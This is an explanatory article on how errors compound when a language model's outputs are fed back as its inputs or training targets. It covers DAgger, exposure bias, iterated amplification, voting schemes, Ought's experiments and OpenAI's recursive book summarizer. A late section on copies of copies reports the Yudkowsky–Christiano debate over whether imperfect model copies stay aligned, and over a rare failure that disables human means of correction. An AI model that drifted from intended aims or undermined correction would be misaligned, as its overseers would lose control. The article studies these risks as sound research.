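# Distribution shift when a model's own outputs become its inputs

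## Why a model's own outputs are unfamiliar inputs

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it mostly on text that people wrote. Many systems call the model several times and pass its output from one call into the next, for example to revise a draft or to use the answer to a small question in answering a larger one. Each call is a stage. From the second stage on, part of the input is the model's own writing, which can differ slightly or greatly from anything in its training data. Researchers have studied the consequences since at least 2010, first in driving games and robotics and later in text.

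Summarizing a long book is a simple case of a model's outputs becoming its inputs. A model with a short input limit cannot take in a whole novel, so the pipeline cuts the book into passages and the model summarizes each one. The same model then summarizes a batch of these summaries joined together, and the process repeats until one summary covers the book. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes such a system built at OpenAI, typically with 10 to 13 passage summaries in the first batch.

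Only the bottom-level calls receive the source text, in this case the novel. Even these calls include model-written text from the second one onward, because the pipeline puts summaries of the earlier passages before each new passage to give it context. The merge calls receive only summaries. If a passage summary gets a name wrong, the error reaches the merge as a fact about the book, and the model can't check it against the novel.

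### Distribution shift, and who causes it

Most machine learning is based on the assumption that a model's inputs in use come from the same probability distribution as its training inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between these distributions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the shift auto-induced when the system itself causes it. When a crash-prediction model trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the weather causes the shift. A news recommender causes its own shift if it favours inflammatory stories and drives moderate readers away, leaving a more extreme audience. Auto-induced shift can also be desirable. A collision alarm that works changes its own data by making collisions rarer, as its makers intended.

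Krueger and colleagues also distinguish a change in the inputs (covariate shift) from a change in the right answer for a given input (concept shift). The book pipeline mainly involves covariate shift, because the model gets a new kind of page but what counts as a good summary of a given page stays the same.

They were worried about incentives, since a learner might do better by making its future inputs easier. Training gave the book summarizer little incentive to do this, because Wu and colleagues scored every summary separately and passed no reward from a merged summary down to the ones beneath it. The shift was a by-product of training each version of the model on inputs that a different version had written, so the model's own summaries always fell somewhat outside its training distribution. Wu and colleagues judged the effect worse later in the book and especially at higher levels of merging,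 though they did not measure it systematically.

### Outputs as inputs, outputs as targets

A model's outputs can come back to it in two ways, which discussions often conflate. In the book pipeline, the outputs return as input text, while the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. If the text is discarded, the model is exactly as it was. Developers can also use outputs as training targets, which are examples the model learns to reproduce. This changes the weights and therefore every later answer. Over many generations, it can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

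The confusion is understandable, since a training example has both an input and a target, and the model's own text can fill either place. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, sort training methods along these lines:

| Method | Who produces the context | Who produces the target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's examples | teacher | teacher |
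| Reinforcement learning | learner | learner, with weights that depend on reward |
| DAgger | learner, with some help from the teacher | teacher |

DAgger, the method the theory below leads up to, uses a model's own outputs as training inputs but not as training targets.

### How one error in a hundred can become many

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each situation, or state, that the expert encountered. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner errs with probability ε on average over the expert's states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that is quadratic in T:

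total cost of learner ≤ total cost of expert + εT²

One factor of T arises because the learner can err at any of T steps, so the chance that it departs from the expert's path at least once is at most εT. The other factor comes from the steps after that departure. In a driving game, the car may now be on the grass, where the expert never drove, and a low error rate on the road doesn't limit the error rate there. In the worst case, the learner incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, up to T of them.

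With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 25 units of extra cost. If every slip cost one unit and had no consequences, the expected total would be εT, or 0.5. The bound is a maximum, not a forecast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose exact formula gives about 9.4 mistakes at these values. In that example, one slip leaves the learner wrong until a second slip happens to put it right. For small ε, the number of mistakes still grows quadratically with T. At T = 100 the general bound reaches 100, which is the most that 100 steps could cost anyway, so it is no longer informative.

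Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then show what changes if ε is the error rate on the states that the *learner* reaches:

total cost of learner ≤ total cost of expert + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert performing all T steps, then gives the learner the first step, the first two, and so on until the learner performs them all. Each change replaces the expert's action with the learner's at one step, in a state the learner reached. The two actions differ with average probability ε, and each difference adds at most u, so the T changes together add at most uTε. The bound needs no separate term for mistakes the learner makes in states the expert would not have reached, because ε already includes them.

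The second bound depends on u, which is a small constant if the expert could steer back onto the road within a few steps. In the example, the bound is 0.5 with u = 1 and 2.5 with u = 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is about 50 and the bound is 25 again. The two bounds also use the same symbol for different error rates. The first is measured on the expert's states and the second on the learner's own, where the learner may well do worse. Even so, with u = 1, the error rate on the learner's own states would have to reach 50% before the second bound reached 25.

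The theory can be applied to pipelines with some care. In the book summarizer, errors compound along the path from a page to the final summary, so T is the small number of levels on that path, not the total number of calls. But the chance of some error at each level may be far above 1%. The value of u depends on whether a perfect summarizer, taking over at the next level, could correct a false statement from the level below, which it often could not do without the source text.

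### The DAgger loop

The linear bound requires a learner that does well on its own states, and nobody knows those states before the learner exists. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for finding them:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each state together with the expert's action.
2. They train a first learner on these pairs.
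3. The learner performs the task. The expert may take some of the steps in early rounds, so that a weak learner does not spend all its time in hopeless states.
4. For every state that comes up, the expert supplies the action it would have taken.
5. The developers add the new pairs to all the old ones, train a new learner on the whole collection, and return to step 3.

After the last round, Ross and colleagues keep the learner that performs best on validation runs. They repeat the process because a retrained learner makes different mistakes and therefore reaches different states. They also keep the old data, so each new learner still trains on the situations its predecessors got into. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and some learner in the chosen family with a low error rate across all the collected states. They tested the method on a kart-racing game,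 Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. The version in which the expert acted only in the first round often worked best.

For text, the expert can be a person or a stronger model. Li and colleagues trained small models to repair software over many turns. At each turn, they chose at random whether the student or a larger teacher acted, and the teacher supplied the training target either way. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 points more than the best rival training method under the same conditions.

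Training on the learner's own states does not always help. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) studied distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to match a larger one (the teacher). They compared on-policy data, whose contexts the student wrote during training, with off-policy data from the teacher, and varied the loss function and learning rate separately. The best average accuracy over three reasoning tasks was 72% with the student's contexts and 73% with the teacher's. On-policy data did help on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. One possible explanation is that the theory's worst case is rare when test problems resemble the training problems, and that covering the student's own mistakes in training starts to matter when the problems differ.

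### Exposure bias and self-recovery

A model's outputs become its inputs even within a single call of ordinary text generation. During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix that a person wrote, which is called teacher forcing. During generation, the prefix consists of the model's own earlier tokens. The harm caused by this mismatch is called exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the remedies from scheduled sampling in 2015, which mixes the model's own tokens into training prefixes, to on-policy distillation. Many of these remedies were based on the expectation that text would get steadily worse as it got longer.

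He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how serious exposure bias is in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes taken from real articles and prefixes it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, real prefixes should lead to much better continuations, and the advantage should grow with prefix length. Automatic quality scores differed by about 1% at most, and the difference barely grew between 20 and 60 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 5, human ratings differed by 0.02 to 0.04 points for quality and by 0.11 to 0.13 points for how well the continuation fitted its context. The larger gap did not widen with prefix length either.

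Shuffling the words of the real prefix had a larger effect, lowering scores by 6 to 10%. Even then, the model's text tended to return toward normal quality as it wrote further past the shuffled words. He et al. suggest that this self-recovery may stop small errors from accumulating.

The result is good evidence against inevitable decay, but only in a narrow sense. The automatic scores measure resemblance to Wikipedia prose, so a false sentence can still score well. In one of the paper's samples, an article about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam, the model continues from its own prefix by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and listing Mitsubishi Zeros among the aircraft he flew. The text becomes grammatical again, but its account of Headlam's life is still wrong. He et al. point out that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test. Their prefixes were also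 short, at most about 100 tokens.

*DistillLens* (2026) uses a later measure that is closer to the theory, a version of the "excess accumulated error" that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is the model's total divergence from a teacher along text the model wrote, minus a baseline, which is the divergence expected over the same number of steps on teacher-written text. The excess is zero if errors merely add up, but if they compound quadratically, it keeps rising with length as a share of the baseline.

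### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic

The quadratic bound starts from a per-step error rate and assumes the worst about everything else. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyze the whole run instead. They assume that the family of models contains one that matches the expert exactly, that all steps share the same weights, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. Under these assumptions, if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the reward lost by the imitator grows at most linearly with T, even without queries to the expert during training. The chance that a run contains any mistake depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the model family, but not on T. The factor of T comes only from the reward lost after a mistake, and it disappears if the total reward for a run is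 fixed whatever its length. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator relatively worse.

Error can again grow with length if no model in the family matches the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the trained model's error can then exceed that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length T. Consistent with this, behavior cloning got markedly worse with longer tasks in the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), and DAgger less so. The paper suggests that a model family too limited to represent the expert is a more basic cause than a shortage of data.

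Long outputs can suffer for reasons unrelated to a model reading its own text, so poor quality at great length is not by itself evidence of auto-induced shift. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no token depends on an earlier one. The model has a single adjustable number. Nearly all contexts call for a value of 0, but a rare kind, with probability 1/T, calls for 1. In a rare context the loss adds up over all T tokens, so training gives it enough weight to set the number to 1, which makes the model wrong in the common contexts.

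For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient training method that reduces the factor from T to √T. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no efficient method that returns a model of the same class can do better in general.

The disagreement is partly about how error is measured. These results use squared Hellinger distance, a difference between probability distributions that never exceeds 2. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which standard training minimizes and which has no upper limit. Under KL divergence, the penalty for a limited model family does not grow with length. The error from finite data grows linearly with length, but more data reduces it. The two findings are compatible. In the example with the rare context, the best model is very close to the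 target in Hellinger distance but stays a fixed distance away in KL divergence, so a guarantee of being nearly as good as the best model is much weaker under KL divergence.

None of the optimistic results quite covers a pipeline whose later stages were missing from training. Foster and colleagues assume demonstrations of the complete task, but a model that has practised only on pages of novels has seen no demonstration of a merge. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) studies the closely related problem of transfer from single steps to chains, and bounds the total error by the single-step error times a coverage factor. This factor is an upper limit, across all contexts, on the expected number of times a context comes up in a run divided by its share of the training data. With perfect coverage the factor equals T, so ε = 0.01 and T =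 50 give a bound of 0.5, as before. If one kind of context makes up a fifth of the run but only 1% of the training data, the factor is at least 1,000 and the bound is at least 10. If a context never occurred in training, there is no bound.

### Errors that die out, persist or grow

Errors in a loop can fade, persist or grow. As a rough model, suppose each stage multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a and adds a new deviation of 0.01. With a = 0.5, old errors fade and the total levels off at 0.02. With a = 1, old errors stay the same size and the total reaches 0.5 after 50 stages. With a = 1.1, old errors grow and the total reaches about 11.6 after 50 stages.

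Errors die out with the shuffled Wikipedia prefixes. Something similar happens in robot control when the system is stable, meaning a small disturbance shrinks by itself. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study controllers that round continuous movements to a fixed set of values. They show that in stable systems with a suitably smooth controller, the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

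In the multi-step document search systems that *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) examines, each passage found becomes part of the next query, so a wrong passage stays in every later query. A false statement in a chapter summary can likewise persist for as long as later stages copy it.

Errors can grow much faster than quadratically. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem under which a small imitation error can compound as 2 to the power of the number of steps. Errors in text don't follow such a simple rule, and those in a single pipeline can develop differently. Garbled grammar may disappear at the next rewrite, a wrong name may survive every merge, and a mistaken guess about a character's motive may grow if each stage adds more plot based on it.

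## Iterated amplification: learning from answers built out of the model's own answers

DAgger needs an expert who can supply the right action wherever the learner ends up, but some questions have no such expert. For example, nobody can tell at a glance which of two designs for a city's transit system will work better, and waiting ten years for each result would produce too little training data. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on such questions. A person breaks each question into smaller ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions.

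The method is called iterated amplification. It feeds a model's outputs back to it in both possible ways. The model's answers are inputs to the combining step, and the combined answers are its next training targets.

### The training loop

The scheme involves one person and two models. X is the model that should eventually answer the questions. H is the person, who can split a question and combine the sub-answers but may be unable to answer it alone. Asking H for every training example would cost too much, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run side by side:

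1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H writes a sub-question, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H writes a final answer. The system records the whole transcript.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, again with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X trains to produce each of these final answers straight from the question. This is the distillation step.

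At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those in turn. H and X together stay a little ahead of X alone. If all goes well, a single call to X eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of people like H.

H′ is directly exposed to auto-induced shift because its inputs include X's sub-answers, which change as X trains. If H′ were trained only on early transcripts, its inputs would soon differ from its training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting H's decisions on new transcripts throughout training, much as DAgger does.

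One of their tasks, on a small scale, shows how an error spreads. Put the numbers 1 to 8 in a ring, with a rule that moves each number to the next and 8 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after four moves. H splits it in two:

- Where does 1 end up after two moves? X answers 3, which is right.
- Where does 3 end up after two moves? X answers 6. The right answer is 5.

H gives 6 as the final answer, and 6 becomes X's training target for the four-move question. If X learns this target, then for the eight-move question it outputs 6 for the first four moves from 1 and, correctly, 2 for four more moves from 6. The new target is therefore 2, although eight moves should bring 1 back to 1. The training example contains only the question and the final answer, so it doesn't show the original mistake.

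The system can still recover from these errors. H can look up any single move and get the true answer, so it produces correct targets for two-move questions without help from X. Once X has learned that two moves lead from 3 to 5, the system starts producing correct targets for four moves, then for eight. It also discards each training example after about ten uses, so the wrong ones disappear. A chain of models in which each learned only from its predecessor would have no such source of correct answers.

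### Five tasks with exact answers

No person took part in the 2018 experiments. A hand-written program played H in each of five tasks:

- applying a reordering of up to 64 items many times over, as in the ring example
- working out a variable defined through a long chain of other variables
- adding up a function over every input that fits a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
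- finding which label belongs to a group of connected points

X can help with sub-questions only if it has been trained on them. If all its training questions involved 40 moves, a sub-question involving 20 would be outside its training distribution. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose question distributions that also covered the sub-questions. For repeated moves, they first picked a size range at random, so questions with two or three moves came up as often as those with 32 to 63. They noted that the designer would have to construct such a distribution for realistic questions, but they did not attempt to do so.

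Several measures kept bad answers from spreading. Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased only when X predicted at least 85% of its targets correctly. H could return a question mark when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the network task, H's program collected two candidates for the first step of a route, checked both against the actual connections, and compared distances if both were valid. The sub-answers came from a copy of X whose weights were a running average over about 1,000 training batches (Polyak averaging), so a sudden change in X affected its own targets only gradually. Early trials suggested that averaging made training more stable without slowing it much.

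Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with the same kind of model trained on true answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. The program playing H had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, whereas supervised training used tens of millions of correct examples.

Accuracy fell slightly with depth, the number of times a question must be split before it can be looked up. X was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the next lower depth, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once.

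A rough calculation shows how small these losses must have been. Suppose distillation adds an error rate δ at every depth and each answer needs two correct sub-answers from the depth below. The error rate is then at most δ at depth 1, 3δ at depth 2, 7δ at depth 3 and 31δ at depth 5 (the 32-to-63-move questions). At depth 5, that limit is 3.1% if δ is 0.1% and 31% if δ is 1%.

Exact tasks make such low error rates possible, but they leave out much of what can go wrong in prose. A program can check an answer such as "5", and that answer has no style to pass on to the training targets. In their transit example, Christiano and colleagues imagine sub-questions about cost, usefulness and risk. X's answer might be that a design "serves most passengers well", with no mention of night workers. The answer isn't false, so H has no reason to reject it, and the omission becomes part of the target. A habit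 of hedging or a favourite phrase could enter the targets in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues also acknowledged that a hand-written H cannot show whether people can split up real problems. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as "in its very early stages". OpenAI later applied the idea to real prose in a book summarizer that divided the text in a fixed way.

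### Removing errors faster than copying adds them

Christiano had recognized by 2016 that a combined answer is less reliable than the answers it is built from. If H relies on ten answers and each is bad with probability 1%, the combined answer is bad almost 10% of the time. After a few more rounds, failure is nearly certain.

He proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. In its simplest form, three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an answer. All three then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If one copy goes wrong, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognize each other's proposals as good. The group fails only when at least two copies fail. If each fails independently with probability e, the probability of this is about 3e², or 0.03% when e is 1%.

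The argument can be put as a condition on a single round. Suppose every answer draws on ten sub-answers, each chosen by a vote of three, and distillation then adds an error of δ:

error after the round ≈ 10 × 3e² + δ = 30e² + δ

The error falls only if this is smaller than e, which means voting must remove more error than combining and distilling add. When e is 1%, voting cuts the combined error from 10% to 0.3%, so distillation can add up to 0.7 percentage points before the round raises the error. When e is 5%, the error rises to about 7.5% even with perfect distillation. With δ at 0.5%, an error rate that starts below about 2.7% settles near 0.6%, and one that starts higher keeps growing. If δ is above roughly 0.8%, the error grows from any starting point.

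Christiano argued that if voting turns an error of e into something like e², and combining only multiplies the error by a constant, then the two together reduce the error once e is small enough. Voting also reduces capability, because copies that spend time judging each other's proposals have less time for the question itself. He thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the gain would outweigh this loss.

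Distillation can also remove some errors by itself. If the errors in the targets are random, a model that learns the general pattern may be right more often than its targets. The effect can't have been large in the 2018 tasks, where X remained less accurate than the system it copied.

Voting on prose is harder than voting on numbers because two good assessments of a transit plan may have little in common, while two correct copies of the model will both give the same number. In Christiano's example, 99 copies give good answers and one gives a bad answer. If the copies that gave good answers can't recognize the other good answers, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%. Voting also requires that a faulty copy be no cleverer than the others, since otherwise it may persuade them.

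The assumption that copies err independently matters even more. Suppose one question in a thousand leads every copy to the same wrong answer. Voting can't correct these errors, and with ten sub-answers per question they make about 1% of answers wrong after one round. If all copies also share those wrong answers, nearly 10% are wrong after the second round. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification.

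### Copies of copies

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), an early researcher on AI risk, doubted that a sequence of imperfect copies could keep the qualities of the original. He was concerned mainly with alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims people intended, more than with ordinary accuracy. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but training produces inexact imitations. He called a copy with imperfection D a D-imitation, and an imperfect copy of a system made of such copies a DD-imitation. He wanted to know how fast the guarantee of trustworthiness weakens from one copy to the next.

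Christiano thinks this depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy that behaved exactly like him but was five IQ points less intelligent would be nearly as safe, while one that merely passed as human could have any flaw that human judges cannot detect. Even if a copy's outputs were close on average, that would give little protection against errors chosen by a clever adversary.

Yudkowsky also objected that the loop has no outside measure of success. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, also used a slow process (searching through possible moves) to train a fast network, but the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. Developers train a copy to jump straight to the result of 100 steps, run that copy for another 200, and so on. If the original network stops improving at some level, training copies will not improve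 it further, and the developers will get no signal from the procedure that this has happened.

Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the objections, accepted much of this. He agreed that amplification could do no better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. He considered perfect imitation implausible and said his plan did not depend on it. He said imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place", and he aimed for these failures to make the system less competent without giving it harmful goals. For that he relied on further research into having a stronger system inspect a weaker one's reasoning and into finding the inputs on which a model would behave worst. He called both hard problems.

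Yudkowsky and Christiano addressed distribution shift more directly in a later discussion. Yudkowsky expected trained models to behave strangely on unusual inputs, and expected a powerful system to produce such inputs. Christiano answered that the system would be training on the same inputs it produced. Developers would retrain it when the distribution changed, he argued, so errors should remain a small share of the total. DAgger relies on the same reasoning and has the same limit, which is that it works for mistakes people can survive and correct. Christiano agreed that the harder case is a rare failure that disables the means of correcting it.

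In the simple model, the disagreement is largely about δ and shared errors. Christiano's argument requires δ to be small and stay small, but it might increase with each round because the system to be copied becomes more complex. Shared errors are a problem even if δ stays constant, because copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make errors on the same questions. Neither man had measurements of these quantities for realistic questions.

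### People working on pieces of a problem

The research organization Ought tested whether people can solve a problem in pieces without seeing the whole. Ought called this factored cognition. The 2018 experiments had used a program in place of people for this part, whereas Ought used human participants and trained no models.

In late 2018, Ben Goldhaber and Ought had 103 programmers work in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle before handing the notes and code to someone new. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, with 41 people, a one-line bug survived to the end, probably because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A wrong name can persist through a chain of summaries in much the same way. The result is weak evidence of what practised teams could do, since most of the players were new to the format and the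 effort was spread thinly.

Ought (2020) then ran a more controlled experiment. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims and had to assume that the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim and its quotations. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

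Ought analyzed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. The combined verdict matched the expert's on 69% of claims with two-level arguments, 65% with one-level arguments, in which the quotations supported the main claim directly, and 55% when judges saw the claim alone. Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data, and said the results did not show whether the one-level and two-level arguments really differed. Another reasonable choice of cut-offs lowered the two-level figure to 55%.

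The two-level method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, so much of its reliability came from a tendency to reject claims. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read. Averaging their judgments would have let more false claims through, so Ought gave extra weight to the sceptical ones.

With a more lenient cut-off, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the review discussed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. None showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment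 of history. The rebuttal had to consist of quotations, so it could not include this objection. The algorithmic tasks exclude this kind of vague error, and adding more judges of the same kind would not necessarily remove it.

Ought planned to test deeper arguments about longer texts. The researcher Wei Dai later commented on Evans's link post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, calling the results not very conclusive. Dai had found no further reports and asked what had happened to the follow-up.

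### Voting with language models

In an early test of decomposition with a language model, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. When the model worked through one operation at a time, it got 66% right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2% right. Decomposition helped at every depth, but one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

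Redundancy can keep errors from building up over a long chain of calls. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, made one move and wrote out the new position, which became the input for the next call. At every step the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

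If each sample is wrong with probability e and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the wrong answer first gains a lead of k votes is approximately:

error after voting ≈ (e / (1 − e))ᵏ

If e is one in a thousand, requiring a lead of two votes leaves an average of about one wrong move in the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three leaves about one wrong move in every thousand attempts at the puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little extra voting.

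The errors also have to be reasonably independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that was wrong in both. But some steps were harder than average, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Overly long or badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. Discarding them instead of repairing their format reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

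This strongly supports Christiano's claim that redundancy can correct errors faster than they accumulate, but in this task the prompt supplied the strategy and every step had one correct answer. The experiment also involved no distillation.

Later work on self-training combines voting and distillation. A model answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes its training target. This resembles a round of amplification without a person, except that no step splits the question up. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), such training on mathematics problems initially improved a model about as fast as training on true answers, and at its best roughly doubled the original performance on three test sets, but performance could collapse with longer training.

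*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a majority can be wrong. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, and more votes fix that. The model's most common answer may also be wrong, in which case more votes make the error more likely. With two possible answers, taking the majority of three votes raises a 60% chance of being right to about 65%, but lowers a 40% chance to about 35%. The model's answers alone cannot generally show which case applies.

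*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how training turns a false majority into a feedback loop. Training rewards the samples that agree with the majority's wrong answer, so the model gives that answer more often and the next majority is larger. The share of questions with a false majority also rises sharply with difficulty. This is a problem for amplification, which is meant for questions too hard for anyone to answer directly.

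Other experiments show the same split. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the largest gains where the majority was right but the model was unsure, and losses where the model was confidently wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes a model trained to read charts on its own majority answers. On types of chart not in the training data, it became less accurate while its answers agreed with each other more.

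A small set of questions with known answers is enough to detect a collapse and stop training in time, according to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Such a set is easy to find for mathematics problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposals for training models on hard-to-supervise tasks. The method is intended for questions where such a set may not exist. Checking the model on easier questions would help only if errors on those predicted errors on the harder ones.

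## OpenAI's book summarizer, trained on summaries of its own summaries

OpenAI's labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a novel and more than another hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 small training examples, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. So they divided the task into smaller ones, much as iterated amplification proposes, although a fixed rule split the text and no model learned to summarize a whole book in one step. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques", meaning techniques for supervising models on work that people can't easily check.

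The summarizer was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could handle 2,048 tokens at a time. Models in 2026 can read a whole novel at once and write far better prose, so the quality of its summaries is now only of historical interest. The training problems remain more relevant, and Wu and colleagues reported them in unusual detail, including the ones they never solved.

### Four levels of summary

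A typical book went through one level of passage summaries and three levels of merging:

| Level | Input to each call | Calls per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 600 tokens of the book | about 200 | 128 tokens |
| First merges | 10 to 13 passage summaries | about 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second merges | up to 8 first-merge summaries | about 3 | 384 tokens |
| Final merge | the second-merge summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

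The number of second merges is an estimate based on the other figures. The final summary of a 120,000-token book is at least 300 times shorter than the book. *Romeo and Juliet*, OpenAI's demonstration, needed one fewer level of summaries. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short newsletter item, lists the word counts: 25,433 for the play, 5,809 for the 72 passage summaries, 692 for the seven merged summaries and 116 for the final summary.

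An error can also spread between summaries at the same level, so it can pass through more summaries than there are levels. Each new text was preceded in the input by as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. After 600 tokens of the book and 128 for the answer, about 1,300 tokens remained, enough for about ten full-length passage summaries. A wrong name in the summary of passage 40 would therefore still be in the input when the model summarized passages 41 to 50, and any of those summaries that repeated it could pass it on to later ones. First merges had room for only one to three earlier merges.

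Wu and colleagues also tried adding the preceding pages of the book to the input, which gave the model some text it had not written. Those versions did worse because the input limit was too short for the model to use the extra pages.

Small differences in how a book was divided persisted through the successive rounds of summarizing. The program that split the book into passages chose the boundaries partly at random. Moving those boundaries produced significantly different summaries of the same book, even when the model chose its words without randomness.

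### Training in rounds

Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for passages and merges, but a single model for every level worked better. They trained it in rounds:

1. The best existing model works through part of a book from the passages upward and so produces the input for some chosen call.
2. Labelers either write their own summary of that input or compare summaries that the model has written.
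3. The summarizer learns to imitate the labelers' summaries by supervised fine-tuning. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict which summary a labeler would prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the summarizer so that its summaries score higher with the reward model. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as.
5. The new summarizer can now supply the inputs for another round.

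This is close to DAgger, with labelers as the expert and all old data kept for later rounds. But the inputs came from whichever model was best at the time, which was usually not the one being trained.

Each round of training changes the inputs to the higher levels of the tree. Suppose one round teaches the model to leave out dialogue and name more of the characters. The passages at the bottom stay the same, since the novelist wrote them, but the first merges now receive summaries in a style the model has never practised merging. The inputs to the second merges reflect changes at two levels below them, and the inputs to the final merge reflect changes at three. Labels for the top of the tree therefore go out of date soonest. They also take the most work to produce, since the whole tree beneath them has to exist first.

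Wu and colleagues responded with a three-phase curriculum. In the first phase, the model trained only on the 10 to 13 passages at the start of each book (the "first leaves"). Once those summaries looked reasonable, training also covered the single merge above them (the "first subtree"). In the last phase, the "full tree", the program picked a level at random and then a call at that level, anywhere in the book. The team moved to the next phase whenever the model seemed good enough, and described the schedule as ad hoc.

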